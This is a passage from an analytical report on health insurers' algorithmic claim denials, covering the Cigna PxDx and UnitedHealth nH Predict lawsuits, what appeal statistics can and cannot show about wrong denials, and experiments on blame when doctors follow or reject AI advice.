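Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' legal claims even if it were right. It gave no figure of its own in the joint report. It calls the article misleading and inflammatory, but relies on the article's statement that PxDx cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer of Cigna who helped develop PxDx, cooperated with ProPublica's reporting.

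Even if the average is correct, it doesn't show how the doctors spent their time. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a batch of 500 claims also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. She might use those minutes to confirm that the batch contains one kind of test and that the policy excludes it for the diagnosis on the claims. She would have checked the rule without reviewing each patient's case. That could be a sensible way to monitor a system, but it is hard to call it a doctor's decision about each patient. If the internal records log what each doctor opened, they could show whether anyone did even this check.

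### Why pushing the button was not enough

Six patients brought Kisting-Leung v. Cigna in California in 2023. They had coverage through employers' health plans, which the federal law ERISA regulates, and alleged that these plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise even on the patients' own account, because the doctors they accused of using the algorithm were medical directors.

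Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He applied the test most favourable to Cigna, which lets the company's reading of the plan stand unless that reading conflicts with the plan's plain language. He still found a conflict, because Cigna's reading let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

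Drozd's reasoning is brief, but he compared the case with an older one about a disability insurance policy that covered people who could not perform "each and every" duty of their job. Under a narrow reading, a person who could still do one trivial task would get nothing, so only someone practically unconscious would qualify. The court in that case rejected this reading. Drozd apparently thought that Cigna's reading would similarly make the promise of a medical director's decision almost meaningless.

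He reached the same result under a California law that reserves such denials for qualified health professionals. He wrote that if the doctors really averaged 1.2 seconds, they could not even have overseen the algorithm.

The ruling helps patients because it distinguishes a signature from a decision, but it doesn't specify how long a doctor must spend on a claim or what she must read. Drozd was also assuming that the patients' account was true. His reasoning might not apply if Cigna proves that its medical directors considered each claim and sometimes rejected the proposed denial.

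The patients lost on their most direct claim, for the benefits themselves. To win, they had to identify the plan terms that entitled them to the care. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose ultrasound claim Cigna had denied, quoted a coverage policy that described such scans as medically necessary for suspected pelvic disease. Drozd held that a coverage policy is a guideline Cigna uses to decide claims, not part of the plan. The complaint also said that Cigna must pay for "covered health services", but he found this too general.

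Cigna later overstated this part of the ruling, telling the court that Drozd had found nothing in the plans that prohibits a system like PxDx. Drozd ruled there only on whether the patients had identified a right to benefits, and two pages later he held that using PxDx as they described would violate the plans' terms.

The judge gave the patients permission to rewrite the failed legal claim, but they chose to go ahead without it. The case is therefore about how Cigna made its decisions, and the court may never rule on whether Cigna should have paid for a particular patient's test.

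### Proving that PxDx handled a claim

Three of the six patients, including Kisting-Leung, lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that PxDx had handled their cases. They therefore lacked standing, the personal stake that a court requires before it will hear a claim.

On this point the judge looked beyond the complaint to a sworn statement that Cigna had submitted from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. Kessel said that whenever Cigna denies a claim through PxDx, it sends the patient and the provider a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Cigna had no such letters for these three patients, so she concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their claims.

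The patients argued that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, in which case a missing letter would prove little. But they offered no evidence for this. Drozd found no genuine dispute, and with evidence from only one side, he could hardly have decided otherwise. Still, the patients had to answer a statement about Cigna's internal process before the two sides had agreed on a timetable for exchanging documents, and Cigna held almost everything that could have contradicted Kessel.

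According to the complaint, Randall Rentsch's 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, but he understood what that meant only when he read about it in 2023. The letter helped connect his case to PxDx, but it also led Drozd to dismiss his claim under California's unfair competition law as too late, because it had given Rentsch enough information to sue earlier. His ERISA claim for breach of duty survived because its deadline depends on what he actually knew.

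About a month after the ruling, Cigna denied that, around the date given in the complaint, it sent Rentsch a letter about the treatment described there. Cigna may be disputing only those details, but both sides still have to prove whether he received the letter the complaint says he did.

A patient who sees "PxDx" in a letter has no particular reason to suspect that a doctor may not have opened the file. A more useful notice would include what the software checked, what it proposed, and which documents a doctor then read. The insurer would also need to keep that record for each claim, so that a court would not have to infer from a missing letter which process the insurer used.

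### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict makes forecasts about patients who go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Its operator, naviHealth, began managing this kind of care for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and became part of the group in 2020. The lawsuit, Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth, concerns people with UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans.

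UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid. It estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how much they are likely to recover, and whether they might need to return to hospital. If a patient will probably leave in two weeks, for example, staff can arrange safety equipment at home before then.

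Two groups of staff then decide on coverage. Care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, work with the patient and the facility. They can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the facility, the case goes to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and may end coverage. In early 2026 naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators handling continuing stays, 460 handling prior authorization, and 122 medical directors.

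The company says that nH Predict makes no coverage decisions. It says only medical directors issue denials, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Two sworn statements support this account, but the people who made them were speaking for the company, and the patients dispute its central point.

The same filing describes how the tool could affect denials even if no doctor relies on it. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still qualifies. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same pace, but the tool predicts a stay of 14 days for one and 20 for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews around those predictions, the first patient's case could reach the medical director for a possible denial six days earlier, even if the director never sees the prediction.

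UnitedHealth's partial answer is that coordinators use their clinical judgment to set the review schedule and that federal rules require periodic assessments anyway. An early review is also harmless if the coordinator approves more days. Measuring the forecast's effect would require comparing review dates and denials for similar patients who received different forecasts.

UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization reviews "since May 2023", which implies that they did before. It makes a stronger claim about medical directors, saying they have never relied on the tool to deny a prior authorization request.

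### A promise about who decides

According to Georgetown Law, which tracks health lawsuits, the patients and their families accused UnitedHealth of breaking its contracts, breaching the duty of good faith implied in them, enriching itself unjustly and handling insurance claims in bad faith. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law displaced all but the first two legal claims.

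These claims survived because the court can resolve them by reading UnitedHealth's documents. UnitedHealth told members in its coverage booklets that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. Tunheim said the question was whether UnitedHealth had complied with that statement when it allegedly used AI. In June 2025, he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the booklets' terms.

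The outcome therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth's staff made the decisions, as the company had promised, rather than on whether the denials were medically correct. If its staff did decide, UnitedHealth could win even if many denials were wrong. That would be a strange result for a patient who left a nursing facility too early, but Tunheim had held that Medicare law kept him from deciding whether patients were entitled to more care.

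In the Cigna case, Drozd rejected the idea that a doctor's formal approval is enough, which should help the patients. That reasoning doesn't bind the Minnesota court, though, and it concerned a different kind of plan. Cigna describes its doctors' work as a quick check of codes against a policy, while UnitedHealth describes an individual review of clinical information. If UnitedHealth can prove that its medical directors work this way, the comparison with pushing a button will be weak.

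The patients also rely on a promise to explain denials in writing. When coverage in a nursing facility is about to end, the patient receives a standard notice. UnitedHealth says a detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals, and that Medicare's regulator controls the content of both documents. The patient or a relative therefore has to decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons. Nothing in UnitedHealth's description of the notices or its list of the documents it has produced suggests that patients learn what nH Predict predicted for them.

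### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth tried to limit the evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors. It first proposed splitting the case into stages and starting with that question, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which she issued in March, then decided a long dispute over documents. The table shows the main results.

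| Subject | UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Its design goals, expected benefits, how it works, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies | How it assesses nursing-facility claims, from 2017 onwards | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Money | Savings it expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
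| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI review board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI for care after hospital | Internal inquiries into its other algorithms |

The staff records may be the most useful. If managers judged coordinators by how closely patients' stays matched the forecast, the forecast would have affected coverage even if every policy described it as a planning aid. If managers did not consider the forecast in evaluations, that would support UnitedHealth's account. Elkins also ordered the company to name the coordinators and medical directors involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, so the lawyers can question people who worked on ordinary cases.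 UnitedHealth had named only the medical directors who reviewed the plaintiffs' claims.

The contract claims depend on who made the decision. A training slide or a performance target is probably better evidence of that than source code, which can't show whether a doctor felt free to disagree with the forecast. But without the code and the underlying data, outsiders will find it harder to check how accurate nH Predict is or whether it treats some patients unfairly.

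As with the faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County, the most informative cases would be those where the forecast was clearly wrong. If coverage still ended on the predicted date for patients whose records showed they needed more care, UnitedHealth's account would be much harder to believe. The overall share of patients whose coverage ended on the predicted date would not settle the question, just as an agreement rate would not.

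UnitedHealth objected to producing documents from before July 2019 because it had not yet started using nH Predict. Elkins wanted them because they predated the tool and could show whether policies, incentives and denials changed when UnitedHealth began using it.

### What the Senate investigation adds

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to Elkins's summary of the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

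That is a large increase and justifies looking further, but it is weak evidence that the tool caused the denials, because UnitedHealth started using naviHealth and its tool at the same time. It handed the work to an organisation with its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have raised the denial rate. The pandemic also began within a year and changed which patients went to hospital and where they went afterwards.

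The figure may also cover more than nursing facilities. Care after a hospital stay includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Comparing denial rates in these settings with those in nursing facilities would help show whether the tool contributed to the increase. For example, using invented numbers, if the denial rate rose from 10% to 22% in nursing facilities and from 10% to 20% in rehabilitation hospitals, most of the increase would need an explanation other than the tool. If the rate had stayed at 10% in rehabilitation hospitals, the case against the tool would be much stronger but not conclusive, because naviHealth might have managed the two kinds of care differently in other ways.

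Elkins refused the request for policies at those other hospitals because they do not use the tool. Her reasoning makes sense for a contract dispute, and the patients had offered no evidence that the documents were relevant. But the order makes it harder for researchers to compare what happened with and without the tool.

A higher denial rate also doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth argues that Congress expected Medicare Advantage plans to control costs, partly by reducing unnecessary care. Before 2019, some patients may have stayed in facilities longer than they needed to. To separate justified denials from mistakes, someone would have to review the patients' records, or at least the results of their appeals.

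Elkins wrote that the Senate report had "confirmed" the increase, but she was deciding whether documents were relevant. Neither she nor Tunheim has ruled that the increase resulted from nH Predict.

### Where the cases stand

The next big decision in both lawsuits is class certification, which determines whether a few patients can represent everyone in a similar position. The Cigna trial date in the table comes from the earlier schedule, and the other Cigna dates come from the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), in which the two sides asked the judge in August for a short extension. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set the UnitedHealth dates in May.

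| Step | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ask for class certification | October 29, 2026 (proposed) | December 31, 2026 |
| Insurer files its opposition | January 11, 2027 (proposed) | March 4, 2027 |
| Deadline for motions to decide the case without a trial | May 17, 2027 (proposed) | July 29, 2027 |
| Trial | November 30, 2027 | Ready from about December 6, 2027 |

The August filing names only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh as plaintiffs. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its last corporate representative is due to be deposed in mid-October 2026. Cigna's lawyers are coordinating the evidence with Snyder v. Cigna, a proposed class action in Connecticut with similar allegations about PxDx, so that each Cigna witness has to testify only once for both cases. A damaging document or a convincing witness could therefore affect both.

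Cigna argues that the patients are too different to form a class because each test has its own coverage policy, some patients appealed and others didn't, and those who saw doctors in Cigna's network generally should not have had to pay the refused bill. The patients reply that they are challenging a single process that applied to everyone. Their argument seems stronger on whether a medical director made the decision than on how much money each person lost.

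The Minnesota patients largely avoid this problem by arguing that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that UnitedHealth would use nH Predict. The patients may therefore not need to prove that each denial was wrong. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked permission to argue that courts cannot award damages based on prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients object in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had known about their theory since 2023 and missed the deadline for this defence by more than a year.

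The plaintiffs still have to connect the denials to the tool. Their proposed class consists of people who lost benefits "due to Defendants' use of nH Predict", so their lawyers will need a reliable way to identify those people from UnitedHealth's records. A log showing that a coordinator opened a forecast would prove that someone used the tool, but not that the patient lost coverage because of it.

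No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, whether they exercised any judgment in that time, or whether nH Predict influenced any decision to end coverage. In ruling on the remaining claims, the courts in California and Minnesota could settle these questions without deciding whether any patient should have received the care their insurer refused.

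## What appeal statistics show about wrong denials

Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the prior authorization denials that patients appeal. Patients appeal only about one denial in nine, so these reversals are weak evidence about the other denials, though critics often treat them as proof that most denials are wrong.

### Denials, appeals and reversals

The most complete figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The reversal rate has been above 80% every year since 2019.

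Figures for 2025 are less complete. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) compiles some of the results that insurers published under a new federal rule. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private plans cover people on low incomes. They reversed 43% on the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

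The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real. The newer figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and it weights each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of appeals. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so for most purposes the 2024 figures are still more useful.

Appeals are much rarer over bills for care the patient has already received. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed roughly 263,000 of them, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered.

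The highest reversal rates are for nursing care after a hospital stay. The US health department's inspector general examined 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, these insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals.

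### How many of the denials could be wrong

Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients appealed 115 and won 93. Insurers upheld 22, and nobody challenged the other 885. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3% (if all 885 unchallenged denials were right) to 97.8% (if they were all wrong).

In the general formula, a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r is the share of appeals they win, and u is the share of unappealed denials that are wrong.

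Wrong share of all denials = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The published statistics provide a and r but not u, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the resulting range for four sets of decisions.

| Decisions | Share denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won, at least in part | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 (KFF) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
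| Medicare Advantage nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| Requests in the government's own Medicare coverage, 2022 (KFF) | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% |
| Marketplace claims, 2024 (KFF) | 19% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

These ranges are too wide to rule out much. The same problem applies to the disputed allegation in the UnitedHealth lawsuit that 90% of appealed nH Predict denials were reversed.

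A high reversal rate can also make one group of denials look worse than another even when there is less evidence against it. The insurer Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests in one group of Medicare plans. Patients filed 152 appeals and won 147 of them, or 97%. Its *2025 MEDICAID CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* shows 1,825 denials and 1,027 appeals. Patients won 461 of those appeals, or 45%.

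Appeals reversed 6% of all the Medicare denials and 25% of the Medicaid ones, even though the reversal rate among appealed denials was about twice as high for Medicare. On the same assumptions as before, between 25% and 69% of the Medicaid denials were wrong, and between 6% and 99.8% of the Medicare denials were. The Medicaid range is narrower because patients challenged more than half of those denials. These figures are rough because, under federal guidance, insurers are supposed to count all levels of appeal together, so a denial that someone appealed twice may be counted twice.

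### An audit that did not depend on appeals

Estimating u requires checking denials that nobody appealed. For an earlier report, HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general had coding experts and doctors review a sample of denials, whether or not the patient had appealed. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), the sample contained about 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019, and the investigators judged 13% of them wrong.

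In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. If all of these reversals corrected mistakes, unappealed denials account for at most 7 percentage points of the audit's 13% error rate. At most about 8% of unappealed denials would then be wrong, compared with more than 80% of appealed ones. This is good evidence that the reversal rate greatly overstates how often insurers wrongly deny care.

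The estimate is rough because, with 250 cases, chance alone could move the 13% by about four percentage points in either direction. The audit also predates many of the AI tools that insurers now use, as well as a rule, effective for 2024, that bars Medicare Advantage plans from using stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. The auditors had identified stricter criteria as one cause of wrong denials. WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) describes a separate study of one large insurer, in which such criteria accounted for roughly 15% of prior authorization denials.

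AHIP, the health insurers' trade body, responded to the audit by saying that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That means denials are rare, but it doesn't contradict the audit's finding that 13% of them were wrong. If that rate still applied in 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied more than 500,000 requests that year.

### Strong cases and missing documents

Appealed denials probably differ from unappealed ones partly because people with strong cases appeal more often. A doctor's office that handles hundreds of denials a year learns which ones it can get overturned, and probably doesn't spend time on the others. Even if insurers rarely made mistakes, a clinic that chose its appeals well could win most of them.

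After the inspector general's 2026 report on nursing facilities, the insurers' trade group AHIP emphasised a different reason for reversals, saying that they often happen because a doctor's office sends information that was missing from the original request. AHIP also complained that the inspector general did not separate denials for administrative reasons, such as missing documents, from those based on medical judgment (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

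Some evidence supports this explanation. According to Stanford Health Policy, insurers don't have direct access to patients' medical records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. An executive at Duly Health and Care, a large medical practice in Illinois, told Bloomberg that about 60% of its successful appeals concerned administrative errors, such as missing records or confusion about what the insurer required (Los Angeles Times, *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win*, 2026). If only the other 40% corrected an insurer's mistake, and the same were true nationally, the minimum share of wrong denials in 2024 would fall from 9.3% to 3.7%.

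But an administrative denial can also be the insurer's fault. The 2022 audit found that some insurers had wrongly denied requests after asking for documents they did not need. Unclear instructions may also cause confusion about requirements. Duly's figure doesn't separate these cases from ones where a clinic forgot a page, and it comes from a single practice.

"Additional documentation" can also include documents the insurer already had. If Ruth Dolan sent her plumber's report again and a second handler read it, the insurer might record that it paid after receiving additional documentation. Her successful appeal would then support the insurers' explanation, even though the first handler had everything he needed.

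UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. That rate is hard to explain by strong cases alone, because it means appeal reviewers were hardly distinguishing between patients. Missing paperwork could be the cause, but an insurer that saw this pattern could ask for the missing documents before refusing the request and spare a patient in hospital the delay.

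LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* treats the high success rates as a sign that the first decisions were often wrong. LeadingAge represents care providers, who earn more when insurers approve more stays. The inspector general concluded more cautiously that insurers had initially denied necessary care to "some" patients, which seems right on this evidence.

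Reversal rates also depend on what happens after an appeal fails. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or on the marketplace. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that automatic review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to review appeals more closely. Insurers may also drop some denials they could have defended, because paying is less trouble than sending the case for independent review. Either could help explain why Medicare Advantage has a higher reversal rate than the other two markets, even if its original decisions were no worse.

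### What independent reviewers decide

A reversal on external review is better evidence that a denial was wrong, because the reviewer doesn't work for the insurer. But external reviews are rare. Marketplace patients requested at least 5,881 in 2024, or about seven for every 100,000 denied claims. KFF could not calculate how many the patients won because the government withholds small numbers to protect privacy or reliability, and too many insurers had fewer than ten cases.

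KFF describes a study of four states that publish their external review decisions. Reviewers reversed almost half of the denials they saw, and 30% of those for certain genetic tests for cancer, with wide variation between states. External reviewers therefore often disagree with insurers, even though the insurers have usually already upheld the denial once.

This makes it hard to assume, as the calculation above did, that every upheld denial is right. Without that assumption, the upper limit rises from 97.8% to 100%. But the half that reviewers reversed is no better an estimate for all denials, because patients who get this far are even less typical than those who file a first appeal. They have already lost once and decided to continue, often with a doctor's help.

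### Why so few people appeal

Many patients don't know they can appeal to someone outside their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they did not. Awareness was highest among people with Medicare (58%) and lowest among marketplace customers (34%). The question was about outside review, so more people may know they can ask the insurer itself to reconsider.

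Knowing about the right to appeal is evidently not enough to make people use it. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year had filed a formal appeal. Some of the others probably had problems that weren't denials or solved them with a phone call, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten gave up on a valid case.

Mello and colleagues attribute the low appeal rate partly to patients' difficulty understanding the explanations in denial letters. A patient who can't tell whether the insurer objected to the treatment, the clinic or a missing form doesn't know what to send back.

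Illness makes it harder to appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that people generally aren't having their best day when they deal with an insurance dispute. Older patients with cognitive decline may be especially unable to appeal, and the relatives who take over are often new to the system and in the middle of a family crisis. These patients could easily have stronger cases than the people who do appeal. If so, u would be higher than one would expect from assuming that people with strong cases tend to appeal.

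Deadlines presumably also stop some people, though the KFF survey doesn't show how many. For a patient waiting in hospital for a nursing-facility place, the formal deadline may matter less than the time an appeal takes, because the family might accept a discharge home or pay for the first week themselves before an appeal could help.

Other people have good reasons not to appeal. Some denials are plainly correct, and some treatments have an acceptable alternative that the insurer covers. Patients who have already had the care may owe nothing if the doctor is in the insurer's network, which could help explain why marketplace patients appeal only 0.3% of denied claims. A low appeal rate is therefore a poor measure of how many people have lost care they should have had.

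### AI tools for writing appeals

If the effort of appealing is a large part of the problem, software that drafts appeals should help. Mello and colleagues describe tools that identify which denials are most likely to be reversed and write appeal letters from the patient's medical record. They are hopeful about this use of AI but say that evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance is still scarce.

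The Los Angeles Times article describes the case of Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher with a rare bile duct cancer. Her insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas, paid for extensive tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant, then repeatedly refused to cover the operation. She won approval with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeals, and received the transplant in May 2026.

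This case shows that a patient can win with such a tool after several refusals, but this patient was determined, had support from a leading cancer hospital, and might have won with an ordinary letter. Researchers could test whether the tool makes a difference by offering it to a random half of patients with new denials and comparing how many in each group appeal and how many receive the care.

National figures show no sign of a surge in appeals up to 2024. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that patients appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023 and was 11.5% in 2024. Many of the tools are newer than that, and the published 2025 percentages can't show whether appeals have increased since.

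If the tools do become widely used, reversal rates will be even harder to interpret. Suppose patients now appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials and win 93. With cheap drafting software, they might appeal 300 and win 180. Almost twice as many people would have a denial reversed, but the success rate would fall from 81% to 60%. An insurer could present that drop as proof that its decisions had improved, even though they were the same.

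### What the statistics leave out

The national figures on denials and appeals don't separate denials recommended by software from other denials. They also don't show whether the reviewer opened the medical record or considered overriding the recommendation. Stanford Health Policy concluded in January 2026 that the public data can't show whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse. For most employer health plans, even basic denial rates aren't public.

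The inspector general's nursing-facility report comes closest to a comparison. NaviHealth, which operates nH Predict, processed half of the requests and denied 14% of those. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them.

These figures can't be used to compare decisions made with and without AI. These requests date from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such reviews by then. If that is true, the high denial rate needs another explanation. The other insurers and contractors may have used their own software.

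Maryland has started to collect the missing information by requiring insurers, since October 2025, to report whether they used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in making a denial, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*. The first quarterly reports were due in January 2026, as ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* notes. The sponsor of a bill on human review of complaints about AI-assisted denials withdrew it in February, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

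A yes-or-no answer is a start, but "software tool" is so broad that careful insurers might answer yes for almost every denial, while others might answer no whenever a person made the final decision. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied through the use of technology, and it could have the same problem.

The data would be more useful if each request were recorded separately, with the type of service and the contractor, as the inspector general has recommended. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation. Yaver adds that insurers should have to record a reason for every reversal. The table combines these suggestions with the fields needed to study human sign-off.

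| Field | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Type of service, diagnosis, urgency and contractor | Whether assisted and unassisted denials involve similar cases |
| Each tool used and its task, such as routing, summarising or recommending | Where in the process mistakes begin |
| The software's recommendation and the reviewer's decision | How often reviewers override, and in which direction |
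| Documents the reviewer opened, and time spent | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence |
| Reason for the denial | Whether the problem was paperwork, policy wording or medical judgment |
| Reason for any reversal, and whether the insurer already had the evidence | Whether the appeal corrected a mistake in the first review |

Insurers would need to provide these fields for approved requests too, because denial rates depend heavily on which requests an insurer counts. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance denied 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both companies denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. Software that sends only doubtful cases to reviewers can also make the reviewers' denial rate look high, even if the number of denials has not changed.

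Even with these records, a simple comparison of denials made with and without software could mislead, because insurers may use software for routine scans and leave transplants to doctors, or the reverse. Researchers would learn more if an insurer introduced a tool in some offices before others, which would let them compare similar requests from the same months.

They would also need to audit a sample of denials that nobody appealed, though it could be fairly small. Suppose independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials from 2024 and found 10% of them wrong. If every reversal on appeal also corrected an error, about 18% of all denials would have been wrong, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Without the audit, the share could be anywhere between 9.3% and 97.8%. With separate samples of 400 assisted and 400 unassisted denials, the auditors could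 only just detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%.

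## Experiments and surveys on blame and fairness

Researchers use vignettes, which are short written cases, to study whom people blame for a wrong denial and whether a refusal seems fairer when a person has signed it. Appeal statistics don't show either. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, give each group a version of the case that differs in one feature, and ask everyone the same question. If one group reads that Ruth Dolan's handler followed the software and another reads that he overrode it, his choice probably explains any clear difference in how much they blame him.

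Vignettes are good for isolating a cause, but they measure reactions to a written scenario. Participants hear no lawyers or witnesses, and nobody's money depends on their answer. Most of the experiments on blame also concern doctors treating patients, so applying their results to insurance involves some guesswork.

### Doctors who follow or reject the machine

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score means less blame.

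In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to German doctors. They chose Germany because its courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The table gives the average ratings.

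| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the high dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the high dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

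(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, American participants rated doctors who followed the AI's advice 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's rating by only 0.68 points, so participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was normal. They even rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice as more reasonable than one who rejected the same advice.

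By 2023 the benefit of following the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points among American participants. Tacconelli and colleagues call their study a successful replication, which is fair, since the four versions came out in the same order. But the effect was about a third as large, and they found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice to give the high dose. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

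The German doctors were more lenient overall, but they gave their lowest rating to the colleague who had rejected standard advice. Replacing jurors with experts may therefore not remove the penalty for overriding advice.

Hindsight probably explains part of this penalty. If a patient suffers after the doctor rejects the AI's advice, the advice appears to have been right, whereas if the doctor accepted it, the AI was wrong too. Participants may have judged the doctor partly by how the advice turned out, which the doctor could not have known when deciding.

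### Missing what the AI found

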